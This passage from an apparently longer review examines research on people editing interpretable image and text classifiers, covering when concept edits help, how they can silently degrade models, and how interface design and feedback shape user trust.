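In the weighted data, monitors appear in half the photographs with a bookcase and half of those without a bookcase. A bookcase no longer helps to predict a monitor, so the retrained model is less likely to rely on bookcases or a proxy for them.

Very large weights can make training unstable when some combinations are very rare, so CBDebug also alters some photographs, mostly those with low weights. For a model with text concepts, it blends the photograph with a generated picture of a marked concept and keeps the label. For example, it might add a faint overlay of bamboo to a photograph of a waterbird on a lake, which would still be labelled "waterbird".

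Enouen and Galhotra used two kinds of model on two sets of photographs. In one set, Waterbirds, birds are pasted onto backgrounds, and the training photographs mostly show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The figures below are accuracies on the group where each model did worst, such as waterbirds on land.

| Model and photographs | No edit | Deletion only | Deletion and ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
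|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc model, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc model, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |
| Part-prototype network, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Part-prototype network, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |

On Waterbirds, the same human judgements either halved or doubled the post-hoc model's worst-group accuracy, depending on how the software applied them. Deleting concepts hurt the post-hoc models and slightly helped the part-prototype networks. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this is because the post-hoc models used only 10 to 30 concepts, so few remained after deletion, while the networks had 100 to 200.

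After users removed backgrounds such as "beach" and "forest", ordinary retraining led the model to compensate by using "water" and "bamboo", as the arithmetic of correlated concepts predicts. After retraining with CBDebug, the top five concepts for both classes were bird features, such as "duck-like body" and "iridescent bill".

The results vary a lot. For the post-hoc model on Waterbirds, the standard deviation across the six sessions was 16.2 points, so the 51.9% figure has a standard error of about 7 points. The weights alone, without altered photographs, did about as well, at 55.6%. The method also treats a marked concept as misleading for the whole task, so a user can't reject "bookcase" for monitors and keep it for libraries.

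The users also didn't need to be experts, since they only needed everyday knowledge, such as that a lake isn't part of a duck. When a language model marked the concepts instead, CBDebug reached 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift, close to the results with people. On skin-lesion photographs, where expertise should matter more, the researchers tried only the language model. They measured how often the classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, for which guessing gives 50%. CBDebug raised this from 39.3% to 58.0%, a large gain but still not much better than guessing.

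### People help most when labels are scarce

Older work on text classifiers measured how the value of human advice changes with the amount of data. In 2005, Raghavan, Madani and Jones, in *InterActive Feature Selection*, first tested ideal advice. A program with access to all the labels picked the most informative words, and the classifier used only those. On telling messages about cars from messages about motorcycles, F1 changed as follows:

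| Labelled messages | All words | Ideal choice of words | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.431 | 0.724 | 0.293 |
| 22 | 0.758 | 0.860 | 0.102 |

A model trained on 1,000 labelled messages using all the words had an F1 of 0.899, higher than a model trained on 22 messages using the ideal choice of words. The same pattern held across 42 classification problems.

Real people chose informative words imperfectly, but better than the classifier did early in training. Eight people judged words one at a time, without a list for context. They found 65% of the 20 most informative words for a topic, and 58% of the words they chose were among those 20. A classifier trained on 50 labelled documents found only 38%, and 35% of its choices were correct. The participants rated their own expertise at 2.4 out of 5. They took an average of 2.8 seconds to judge a word, compared with 14.3 seconds for a document.

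Before training, Raghavan and colleagues then multiplied the values of the words people had chosen by ten. They kept the other words so that a useful word the person had missed could still count. This significantly sped up learning. The test replayed recorded choices, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a classifier that kept changing.

Wong and colleagues extended their 43-person study in a 2013 paper led by Shubhomoy Das, which compared human advice with another easily obtained source of information, unlabelled messages. Adding unlabelled messages sometimes made the classifier worse. Overall, adding what people had said about words consistently improved performance, with or without the unlabelled messages, though some participants' advice did harm.

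### Concepts that look irrelevant

In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' study, the size of the gain varied widely between scenarios:

| Class and misleading companion | Before editing | After volunteers' deletions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboards with cats | 52.0% | 78.7% | 26.7 |
| Cars with snow | 62.0% | 77.7% | 15.7 |
| Beds with cats | 70.0% | 81.3% | 11.3 |
| Forks with tomatoes | 60.0% | 64.2% | 4.2 |
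| Televisions with fireplaces | 42.0% | 45.9% | 3.9 |
| Paintings with lamps | 58.0% | 60.7% | 2.7 |

Volunteers can easily tell that a cat isn't part of a keyboard, but they could reasonably hesitate over lamps and fireplaces, which belong in the same rooms as paintings and televisions. Hesitation explains only part of the difference, though. Even the greedy deletions added only about 6 points for televisions and paintings, so there was little to gain from removing concepts on the list of ten.

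A concept can also look irrelevant and still be useful to the model. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models* identifies 13 such concepts, including "fender" for dogs and "ruminant" for birds, in a linear model that sorts photographs into ten classes. Setting their contributions to zero lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%. The test photographs came from the same distribution as the training photographs, so whatever those concept scores had picked up in training still worked on them.

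*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* gives a small example of how an irrelevant concept gets a large weight. Suppose the right output depends only on concept g₁. It is 0 while g₁ is below 0.5 and then rises as 10(g₁ − 0.5). A straight line can't follow that bend. Now add an irrelevant concept whose score happens to be g₂ = 1 − 2g₁ while g₁ is below 0.5, and 0 above it. Apart from random noise, the right output is then exactly

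10g₁ + 5g₂ − 5

In this example, a linear model predicts the output from two concepts, g₁ and g₂, as 10g₁ + 5g₂ − 5. When g₁ is 0.2, g₂ is 0.6 and the prediction is 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. When g₁ is 0.8, g₂ is 0 and the prediction is 8 + 0 − 5 = 3. Both predictions are correct. The model gives g₂ a weight because the output doesn't follow a straight line in g₁, and g₂ corrects for this. A user who deletes g₂ removes that correction. In a simulation with noise, a linear model explained 94% of the variation in the output with both concepts and about 80% with g₁ alone.

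The paper's remedy is to replace each weight with a curve, so the model can fit the bend using g₁ itself. On the ten-class photographs, the researchers found only five plainly irrelevant concepts in the model with curves, and removing them lowered performance by 1.1 points. But a curve is harder to edit than a weight, because reducing a concept's influence no longer means changing a single number.

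It is also unclear how much the concepts' names matter to a model's accuracy. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with meaningful concepts only marginally outperformed models with random vectors in their place, and accuracy rose as the researchers added more random vectors. A score called "fender" may therefore help a model recognise dogs simply because it gives the model another way to tell photographs apart. Deleting the score can still be right if the pattern behind it won't hold in future photographs, but the user needs some reason to expect that.

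The successful deletions in the post-hoc study had such a reason, because the researchers had built the shift into the test. Each scenario also had only 250 training photographs, few enough that a person could improve on most of what the model learned. In InFiConD's user study, by contrast, the models learned from 10,582 photographs, and Huang and colleagues describe no shift between those and the validation photographs. In that setting, a correct judgement about "shop" or "meat" can do little to raise the score, which is consistent with the 0.2 points that the later rounds added for bicycles.

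## When do edits make a model worse without anyone noticing?

Silent degradation is a loss of quality that doesn't show up in the figures the user sees. If a model has already learned from plenty of data, a user's edits may add little, but the score on the screen can still go up. The most direct evidence on whether silent degradation happens comes from text classifiers, whose users edited words instead of concepts.

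### A higher score without a better model

In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked 25 people with some training in machine learning to improve a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it used about 6,460 words and short phrases. The software picked the 56 most informative and showed them one at a time. It trained one model with each word and one without it, and displayed both F1 scores. The participant then kept or removed the word.

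Each participant's model learned from 400 reviews, and the displayed scores came from another 100. Wu and colleagues set aside 2,500 more as a test set.

| Reviews used for scoring | Average F1 before | Average F1 after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 behind the displayed scores | 0.767 | 0.807 | +0.040 |
| The 2,500 kept aside | 0.774 | 0.763 | −0.011 |

The drop on the test reviews was not statistically significant (p = 0.230), so the study doesn't prove that the edits did harm. It found no benefit either, although the displayed score clearly improved. Results varied widely among participants, and Wu and colleagues found nothing in the participants' choices that explained who succeeded. Even for people whose models improved, the score rose and fell along the way.

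The evidence of harm may be stronger than the p-value suggests. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.019 for the changes in test F1. With 25 people, the standard error is about 0.004, which puts the average change almost three standard errors below zero. That would normally be significant, so one of the published figures may be wrong.

The differences between the two models' displayed scores were also probably mostly noise. They averaged 0.049 when they favoured keeping a word and 0.043 when they favoured removing it, and each average is larger than the total gain from all 56 decisions. One word out of 6,460 is unlikely to matter that much. Random forests depend partly on chance, and with only 100 reviews, a single changed prediction moves F1 by about 0.01.

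The participants relied more on their own judgement than on the noisy scores, but this didn't protect them from a misleading rise. They removed an average of 28.3 words, and only about half of those removals agreed with the displayed scores. In a statistical model of their choices, a word's emotional strength counted about three times as much as its score. They also rated the importance of their own knowledge of the words at 4.24 out of 5, compared with 1.96 for the score.

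### When simulated edits helped

Wu and colleagues then simulated users in 97,200 runs. The simulated users judged words by emotional strength, by the displayed score, or by a mixture of the two that matched the real participants' choices. They deleted words, replaced them with longer phrases, or tried to fix misclassified documents one by one. The researchers also varied the learning algorithm, the kind of text, the amount of data and how strongly training discouraged complex models. Each run ended after the simulated user rejected 1,000 edits in a row.

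None of the three ways of judging words had a detectable effect on test F1 overall. The amount of data made a clearer difference:

| Labelled texts, including those behind the displayed scores | Average effect of editing | Standard deviation of the change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Improvement (p < 0.001) | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | None detected | 0.013 |
| 5,000 | Loss (p < 0.001) | 0.009 |

With 32,400 runs for each amount of data, even a tiny average effect would be statistically significant, and judging by the standard deviations, most changes were probably small. The direction of the effect matches an older finding by Raghavan and colleagues that advice about words helps most when labels are scarce. But Wu and colleagues point out that the older work didn't separate its development data from its final test data.

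Editing also helped when training discouraged complexity so strongly that the model was already poor, but the edited model was still poor. Among the three algorithms, only logistic regression showed a significant effect, and that effect was negative. Logistic regression is the closest of the three to InFiConD's linear students, which learn from 10,582 photographs. The comparison is loose because those students use concepts and copy a teacher's answers, but it gives no reason to expect them to avoid this problem.

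### Counting the same data twice

An edit can mislead by returning information the model already had. A user sees that the model treats a word as important, becomes more confident that the word matters, and says so. If the software treats that opinion as independent knowledge, it counts the training data twice.

*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) tested a correction for this. The model predicted the star ratings of kitchen products from 824 words and phrases, using only 500 training reviews. Participants used sliders to rate how likely each of 70 words and phrases was to be relevant. The sliders started at the model's estimates for 22 of the 45 people in the analysis and at zero for the other 23.

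Suppose the model's estimate for "buy this" is 0.70 and a user moves the slider to 0.77, which were the average values for this phrase. Software that treats 0.77 as independent evidence multiplies the odds:

(0.70 / 0.30) × (0.77 / 0.23) = 7.8

Odds of 7.8 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.89, which is higher than both the model's estimate of 0.70 and the user's estimate of 0.77. But the user had already seen the model's estimate when she chose hers.

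The correction assumes that she combined the estimate with her own knowledge according to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. It then recovers her own contribution by dividing the stated belief by the displayed one:

- for "relevant", 0.77 / 0.70 = 1.10
- for "irrelevant", 0.23 / 0.30 = 0.77

Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.59 and 0.41, so her own knowledge only slightly favours "relevant". If the software combines that with the model's 0.70, the result is 0.77, the value she gave.

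The same correction gives more weight to a user who disagrees with the model. For "recommend", the model's estimate was 0.16 and the users' average was 0.74. Treating 0.74 as independent evidence would give only 0.35, because the low estimate would count against the word again after the user had already overruled it. With the correction, the result is 0.74. (These examples consider each word alone, while the real model also takes account of how words occur together.)

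| Feedback used | Mean squared error on test reviews |
|---|---|
| None | 1.835 |
| From the 23 people whose sliders started at zero | 1.749 |
| From the 22 people who saw the estimates | 1.744 |
| From the same 22 people, after the correction | 1.705 |

Feedback helped in both groups even without the correction, so double counting reduced the benefit but didn't make the model worse than it would have been with no feedback. The correction reduced the error for all 22 people.

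However, the correction may go too far. The correlation between people's answers and the estimates was 0.46 for people who saw the estimates and 0.33 for people whose sliders started at zero. After the correction, it was −0.017. Since people who hadn't seen the estimates still partly agreed with them, the correction probably removed some genuine agreement along with the copying.

InFiConD couldn't use this formula directly, because its users give a direction rather than a probability. But its performance charts create the same problem. Someone who uptunes "CRT screen" because the chart shows a predicted gain has added no knowledge about monitors, yet the software still enforces the request as a limit on the weight. A designer could ask for the user's opinion of each concept before showing its weight or chart.

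### How a validation set becomes training data

Showing scores from a separate validation set helps only at first. As Daee and colleagues note, if users change the model in response to those scores, the validation set effectively becomes more training data.

If a user undoes every edit that lowers the validation score, the score can rise even when the edits don't improve the model. In a made-up example, each edit changes the model's answers on ten of 1,449 validation photographs, and each change is equally likely to correct an answer or spoil one, so the edits don't help on average. But the edits she keeps will tend to be those that happened to correct more answers than they spoiled. The average gain is 1.23 photographs per edit, counting undone edits as zero. After 20 attempted edits that affect different photographs, the model gets about 25 more of them right, a gain of 1.7 percentage points,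 but its expected gain on new photographs is zero.

The user has fitted the model to the validation photographs by hand, much as training automatically fits it to the training photographs. A larger validation set slows this but doesn't stop it. With four times as many photographs, and edits that change the same share of answers, the false gain would be half as large.

### Stronger edits can break more than they fix

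Users usually edit a model because they have seen it make a mistake. If they check only whether the edit fixed that mistake, they won't notice any new mistakes the edit caused in cases the model used to get right.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, counted both on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Their edits were test-time interventions, so the model didn't change. For each photograph, they raised the scores of concepts that an automatic labelling system had marked as present. They tried three sizes of increase, and the full increase equalled a typical high concept score.

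| Increase in each score | Accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | – | – | – |
| Half | 87.1% | 41.1% | 2.7% | +2,660 |
| Full | 84.7% | 51.1% | 7.8% | +1,474 |
| Double | 77.3% | 52.8% | 17.3% | −2,240 |

The double increase fixed few more errors than the full increase but turned more than twice as many correct answers wrong. In total, it corrected about 4,800 answers and made about 7,100 wrong. Someone who reviewed only the original errors would see more than half of them fixed and conclude that the strongest edit was the best.

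On photographs of birds, even the half increase turned 9.9% of the right answers wrong, although overall accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. The double increase lowered accuracy to 71.7%.

Shi and colleagues also repeated the half increase with the concept labels shuffled, so the software raised the wrong scores. Accuracy was then 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on the birds, which shows the gains depended on raising the right concepts. The labels may have made the task too easy, though. The system labelled training photographs by looking only for concepts linked to their true class. If the researchers labelled the test photographs the same way, the edits contained a hint about the right answer, and a real user would probably gain less.

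InFiConD's edits change weights and then retrain the model, so these percentages don't transfer to it. Its designers would still need to know when edits stop improving the model and start making it worse.

### Worse results that users like

*Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) tested edits on YourNews, a website that learns keywords from the articles a person reads and uses them to rank other articles. In one version, users could see, remove and add keywords, and the ranking changed immediately. Ten graduate students collected articles for two reports, one on school security and one on food contamination. Each student used the editable version for one report and the ordinary version for the other.

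With the editable version, 75% of the articles the students collected were relevant, compared with 87% with the ordinary one. Their reports also covered fewer of the main events: 71% instead of 78% for school security, and 60% instead of 75% for food contamination. The students still rated their experience with the editable version slightly higher (3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.40), but this difference wasn't significant.

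Students who edited more tended to get worse recommendations. One student removed 15 keywords and added one, and only 30% of their top 20 recommendations were relevant. For the other four students who used the editable version on the same topic, 84% to 100% were relevant. Removing keywords seemed to do more damage than adding them.

These patterns don't prove that editing caused the poor recommendations, because people may edit more when their recommendations are already bad. Ahn and colleagues also suspect that some students removed keywords to get rid of stories they had already read. Because the study measured relevance, those edits would count as harmful even if they did what the student wanted.

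Waern had found in an earlier news study that users improved poor profiles but usually damaged good ones. Ahn and colleagues expected immediate feedback to prevent this damage, since users could see the effect of each edit and reverse it. It didn't, and the researchers think the students couldn't tell a good ranking from a bad one.

### Harm to one group

An edit can raise overall accuracy and still harm a minority. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 loan applications, 900 from one group and 100 from another. An edit corrects 18 decisions in the larger group but introduces 12 errors in the smaller one. Overall accuracy rises by 0.6 points, but accuracy for the smaller group falls by 12 points. Someone who checks 20 applications at random would see about two from that group, far too few to notice the drop.

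Lay people's ideas of fairness may not prevent edits from making a model worse unnoticed. *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (2023) describes retraining one shared model and separate personalised models on feedback from lay people, and measuring individual and group fairness. Individual fairness means that similar people get similar decisions, while group fairness compares outcomes, such as approval rates, between groups.

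Feedback can improve individual fairness and worsen group fairness. For example, users might ask a lender's model to rely only on income and debt. Applicants with the same finances would then get the same decision, which is fairer to individuals by that standard. But if one group has lower incomes, the gap in approval rates could grow. A tool that reports only accuracy would show neither change. If each user has a personalised model, each version could also treat the groups differently.

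### Are concepts safer to edit than words?

The strongest objection to the text studies is that words are a lower-level input than concepts, and Wu and colleagues make a similar point. If a classifier is meant to find documents about wildcats, a user could add species names one by one, but it may be better to give the model a measure of meaning that treats "tiger" and "leopard" as similar. They recommend that tools prompt users for this kind of higher-level knowledge and give them a broader view of the model before inviting changes.

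A concept score combines evidence that would otherwise be spread over many small inputs. Editing a concept should therefore have a larger real effect than removing one word out of 6,460, which makes the effect easier to distinguish from noise.

Even so, InFiConD's edits resemble the fine adjustments that Wu and colleagues warn about. Each sets a new limit on a single weight, and the user can immediately check the score and try again. InFiConD's limits are also binding, whereas Wu and colleagues suggest treating a user's input as advice that may be wrong. They recommend higher-level input, which includes having people inspect the training data and analyse groups of errors as well as giving inputs more meaningful names.

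Experiments with concepts have gone both ways: edits helped in Enouen and Galhotra's tests and did harm in Midavaine and colleagues' replication.

For a 2026 benchmark, Skirzyński and colleagues built models for a task where a person knows the whole rule: checking whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. The models used 27 concepts, one for whether each row, column or block is correct. The researchers then flipped up to 30% of the training labels to imitate human error. A model whose final step learned from these labels lost about five points of accuracy, and an ordinary neural network lost about 20. When they wrote the rule into the final step (a board is valid only if all 27 concepts are true), the wrong labels had no effect.

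That is a good case for high-level input, but few users know a complete and correct rule. The mistaken limit on "has knees" in the same researchers' robot experiment was also high-level input.

It also matters which concepts a person is wrong about. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model, each of which judged about 80% of the robots' concepts correctly. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, but the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model did no better than chance on knees, the concept that needed correcting most often. These were test-time interventions, but a user editing concepts could also do harm if she is right about most of them but wrong about the few that matter most.

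### Checks that would expose the harm

The most basic protection is a test set that nobody consults until the editing is finished. It has to be large enough to detect the gain. If the edited and unedited models give different predictions for 2% of 1,449 test photographs, the 95% margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about 0.7 points, so a one-point gain would just be detectable. For a class with 60 photographs and three differing predictions, the margin is almost six points. If the user returns to editing after a disappointing test result, the next round needs a new test set.

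Control runs can show whether the user's judgement made the difference. One control should retrain the model for just as long without any edits. Others should make the same number of edits, of the same size, to randomly chosen concepts. InFiConD's user study had neither control. At about 30 seconds each, 99 random runs for one class would take less than an hour. If at most four of them did as well as the user, luck would be an unlikely explanation. Each random run should get as many attempts as the user had and keep the best one, or the comparison will favour the user.

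Another control would be a program that just follows InFiConD's charts. If the program does as well as the user, the gain came from the displayed scores. Wu and colleagues' simulations included such a rule, and it did no better or worse than the rules based on knowledge of the words.

Test data should also include situations that were rare in training, such as monitors in rooms without the usual furniture, because retraining may have replaced an edited concept with a proxy that works only in familiar rooms. Results should also be broken down by group. In the robot experiment, 40% of the test robots had a type of foot that was missing from the training data. A model built on the concepts that people would have listed from the training robots was correct for 92% of the robots with familiar feet but only 77% of the others, even after the researchers corrected every concept score. The overall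 accuracy of about 86% did not show this gap. No edit to the listed concepts could have given the model information about the unfamiliar feet, because none of those concepts described them.

Software can also limit how much users learn from the validation set. The simplest way is to show its score only after a batch of edits, or to report only changes larger than the margin of error. Wu and colleagues suggest a more elaborate method, the reusable holdout. The software compares the scores on the training data and the holdout data, and shows only the training score as long as the two roughly agree. If they differ, it shows the holdout score with random noise added, but only a limited number of times. The noise makes it harder to fit the model to the holdout data by trial and error, but it would also hide a real improvement of one or two photographs.

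Synthetic benchmarks allow a more direct test, because their designers know how much each concept should count. Researchers could teach people part of the rule that separates the two types of robot, let them edit a trained model, and measure whether the weights moved closer to the true ones. They could also vary the amount of training data to find where people's edits stop helping. Skirzyński and colleagues caution that their benchmarks simplify real tasks, so accuracy may be higher on them than on real data.

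## What should the interface show, and what does it lead people to believe?

An InFiConD user learns about the model from six panels on a web page. The panels don't show the loss, and they show only some of the weights that retraining changes. They influence which edits she makes and what she believes those edits did.

### Working through the six views

Suppose she wants to fix the TV monitor detector. The configuration view names the dataset and the student model. The student performance view lists the classes, starting with those where the student is furthest behind its teacher. Each class has an upper bar for photographs that contain the object and a lower bar for photographs that don't. Solid blue marks photographs that both models get right, and shaded blue marks those that only the teacher gets right. Solid orange marks photographs that both get wrong, and shaded orange marks those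 that only the student gets right. A long stretch of shaded blue in the upper bar means that the student misses monitors the teacher finds.

Clicking on the class opens a map that places concepts with similar meanings close together, and a ranked list called the student knowledge view. Each row of the list has a bar for the concept's influence, a small what-if chart, image patches, and the uptune and downtune buttons. Clicking on a concept's name opens the concept detail view, which has larger charts and a gallery of images. The user marks the concepts she wants to change and presses a fine-tune button. When retraining ends, the list refreshes, and the edit history gains a row with her changes and the rise or fall in performance since the previous round.

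Eight of the ten participants in Huang and colleagues' study began with the largest shaded blue areas, which show where the student model fails to copy its teacher. Most participants changed between one and four concepts per round. In the solid orange areas, both models are wrong, so a person could add something that neither has. But retraining moves the student towards the teacher's answers there too, so those mistakes are harder to fix.

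In the 2023 version, the buttons were labelled "like" and "dislike", and participants talked about voting. One said, "It's cool that I can just vote for the concepts". Voters expect their vote to be one of many that affect the result, but the software turns each vote into a limit on the concept's weight that training must obey, whatever the data. A label such as "keep this at least 10% above its current weight" would be less friendly but more accurate.

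### What the what-if chart predicts

The what-if chart plots the student's performance against one concept's influence. Huang and colleagues specified in 2023 that the other influences stay constant, but retraining changes them all, so the chart doesn't show how the retrained model will behave.

The three example photographs show a monitor on a stand, a wall of books, and a monitor whose stand is half hidden. Raising the weight of "television stand" from 0.115 to 0.15 and changing nothing else leaves F1 at 0.5. The line on the chart would stay flat until the weight passed 0.405, then jump to 0.8. It would never reach 1, because the wall of books would still count as a monitor. A user who trusted the chart would have left that weight unchanged, even though the retrained weights in the earlier example, with "television stand" at exactly 0.15, classified all three photographs correctly.

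The chart can also lead people to expect too much improvement. Lowering "bookcase" to 0.10 raises F1 to 0.67 if nothing else changes, but the gain disappears if retraining raises "bookshelf" to compensate.

The published examples show how a chart might discourage a useful edit. In the 2026 paper's chart for "television stand", accuracy, F1, precision and recall all fall as the concept's influence rises, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that more influence may not help. In the 2023 scenario, the fictional engineer uptuned "television stand" along with three other concepts, and performance rose by 1.51%. The other three concepts may account for the gain, so the two results don't conflict.

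The falling recall is odd, though. Concept scores are never negative, so raising one weight while the others stay constant can't lower z, and the detector should still find every monitor it found before. The chart probably involves something else, such as a moving cut-off or scores that batch normalisation has shifted below zero, but a user can't tell which from the screen.

One participant said the list gave "a really good indication of effects of tweaking each feature", so at least one person treated the charts as forecasts. The simplest fix is to label them "if nothing else changed". A better fix is to add a second line showing performance after retraining. Each retraining takes 30 seconds or less, so five points on that line would take at most two and a half minutes. That is too slow for every concept on the list but bearable for one the user is already considering. The gap between the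 two lines would show how much the other concepts make up for the change.

### Do the user and the model mean the same thing?

In Huang and colleagues' study, nine of the ten participants used the concept detail view to check what concepts meant. One said, "I'm not sure what set of instruments means here", and opened the view to find out. The phrase could refer to musical, surgical or measuring instruments. Huang and colleagues still report that no concept confused anyone, and conclude that the concepts were unambiguous.

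They usually looked at fewer than 15 images, although some concepts have hundreds. If one image in ten were a bad match, a random 15 would include no bad matches about 21% of the time. The ranked list is an even easier test because it shows the patches that match the word most closely. A concept can look right in its best matches and still pick up something else at middling scores, which also affect predictions. Showing images with high, middling and low scores would be more informative.

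Another participant used the gallery to try to find out whether remote controls appear more often with a monitor or on their own. A dozen images give only a rough answer, and the software could count the cases instead.

### Useful concepts that look wrong

Counts matter most when a concept is useful but looks irrelevant. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied this in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, using classifiers that sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative. "Problems" predicts a positive review, partly because customers write "no more problems", while "fit" predicts a negative one because customers tend to mention fit when a product doesn't fit. The researchers chose only words whose removal made a classifier significantly worse.

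Three hundred people saw such words, each in one of six versions of an interface. With no help, people chose the right sentiment 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. In just 25% of cases, they both chose the right sentiment and agreed that the classifier should treat the word as strong evidence. People given no help could easily remove useful inputs from a model.

The researchers tried three aids: a pie chart of positive and negative reviews containing the word, sample reviews of both kinds, and common phrases from both kinds. The pie chart alone improved people's judgements, but people didn't rate the interface as more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than the version with no aids. Combining the pie chart with samples or phrases improved their judgements and their ratings. None of the aids made people more confident in their judgements.

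When a user downtunes "bookcase", InFiConD could show what share of the photographs with bookcases also contain a monitor, along with a few examples with and without one. It needn't do this for every concept. Qu and colleagues found that a language model's estimates of which sentiment a word conveys correlated at 0.91 with people's judgements, so software could guess which concepts will look wrong to users and explain only those.

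However, the study counted "use this word" as the right answer because the words still helped on test reviews from the same source. If the interface shows only how well a concept predicts on familiar data, it may discourage users from making good corrections, such as deleting "cat" from a keyboard detector. The interface should show the counts alongside a question about whether the pattern will hold where the model will be used.

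### What to show before the user decides

InFiConD displays its ranking before the user has given an opinion. In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues measured how much a display like this influences people. They ran two experiments, each with 180 people, in which a classifier had sorted emails into hockey and baseball. The classifier was 76.5% accurate in one experiment and 94.4% accurate in the other. Some participants saw the three words that most influenced each prediction. Some gave feedback by correcting the label or naming three words that should matter.

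People who saw the classifier's words were more likely to name them. With the weaker classifier, 28% of the words they named were already among its top three, compared with 21% for people who hadn't seen the classifier's words. With the stronger classifier, the figures were 52% and 40%.

The researchers later applied these suggestions with a rule much like InFiConD's. Without retraining, they raised each named word's weight by 20% for the chosen class and lowered it by 20% for the other. Accuracy rose to 86.2% for the weaker classifier and 95.8% for the stronger one. It differed by less than about 0.2 points between edits from people who had seen the classifier's words and edits from people who hadn't. So the display shifted people's answers towards the classifier without making their edits noticeably better or worse.

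Other evidence supports showing users the model's reasons. EluciDebug, the email sorter whose users adjusted word weights, explains its predictions and lets users correct the explanations, an approach called explanatory debugging. According to Smith-Renner and colleagues, EluciDebug's users understood the system and corrected its mistakes better than users of a version without explanations or feedback on words.

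A tool could get some of both benefits by asking for the user's opinion before showing the weights, which would also reduce the risk of counting the training data twice. Giving an opinion on all 584 concepts would be tedious, so the tool could start with the top 20, listed alphabetically.

A live accuracy score also changes how people write rules. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, asked 14 people to write decision rules while an accuracy figure was on the screen. One of them said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". Others rejected more accurate rules because the rules made no sense to them. If the tool is meant to collect people's knowledge, a live score can distract them from expressing it. Without any score, though, they might not notice a serious mistake. InFiConD withholds the real score until the user submits a batch of edits, but its what-if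 charts give users some idea of it beforehand.

### Undoing an edit

InFiConD's history view records what the user changed, but the papers don't describe an undo button or a rule for contradictory edits.

Undo could mean removing an edit's constraint or restoring a saved copy of the model. Removing the ceiling on "bookcase" lets its weight rise again, but a short retraining may not bring it back to where it was, and the other weights have moved in the meantime. Restoring a saved copy reverses every change made since it was saved. All 11,680 weights take up only about 47 kilobytes, so copies need little storage. The software could remove one edit from the middle of the history by going back to the copy saved before it and replaying the later rounds. Removing the third of 14 rounds would mean replaying 11, which would take less than six minutes. When a new edit contradicts an earlier one, the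 software could show the earlier request and let the user choose whether to replace it.

Users also need to see what else changed after an edit. InFiConD reloads its list of top concepts after each round, so a user who remembers the old list can spot a new entry. But a concept that rose from 300th place to 30th wouldn't appear. A short list of the weights that changed most would reveal concepts that replaced the edited one. Ideally the software would also name the likely replacements before the user submits the edit.

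Chen and colleagues built something similar for decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests. Their system, CoExplain, shows the user's rules next to a version the software has tried to improve, with performance figures under each. Users can accept all or some of the changes, and a log lists every rule the software added, altered or removed. Two sliders set how closely the new version must match the old one in predictions and in structure. InFiConD could include a version of the second slider that penalises changes to weights the user hadn't asked to change. A strong penalty would keep the side effects small, but it would also limit how much the other weights could compensate for a bad edit.

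### Does giving feedback raise or lower trust?

People want to give feedback. Participants in a study by Smith-Renner and colleagues rated its importance at 6.4 out of 7 for the weaker classifier and 6.3 for the stronger one. With the weaker classifier, people who gave feedback were less frustrated and trusted the classifier more. With the stronger one, people who had to name important words without seeing the words the classifier relied on trusted it less than people who neither gave feedback nor saw explanations.

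Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found a more general drop in trust when people were asked for feedback. Their 153 participants reviewed three rounds of 30 images from what they believed was a face detector. In half the conditions, participants were asked to fix its mistakes by deleting or drawing boxes, and were told that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds. In the other conditions, they only marked each result as right or wrong. The researchers had prepared all the results in advance. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%, and everyone saw 18 mistakes in total.

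Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who corrected the system's mistakes trusted it less and thought it was less accurate, regardless of how its accuracy changed. The researchers had expected trust to rise when the system improved. Feedback had a modest effect, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust.

The timing of the questions explains part of the conflict. Smith-Renner and colleagues' participants rated the classifier after hearing that it would use their feedback, but before seeing any new predictions. Of those who had given feedback, 82% expected the classifier to correctly classify an email it had previously got wrong, as did 53% of those who had given none. Honeycutt and colleagues' participants had already seen three rounds of results when they rated their trust.

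Timing can't explain why trust was also lower when the system improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing a mistake takes effort and makes the mistake easier to remember. This fits a result from Smith-Renner and colleagues, in which people who suggested words to the weaker classifier rated its current accuracy lower, but trusted it more, than people who gave no feedback. Giving feedback may therefore lower people's opinion of the current model and raise their hopes for its future. Those hopes could outweigh the lower opinion for the weaker classifier because it had more room to improve than a model that is already good.

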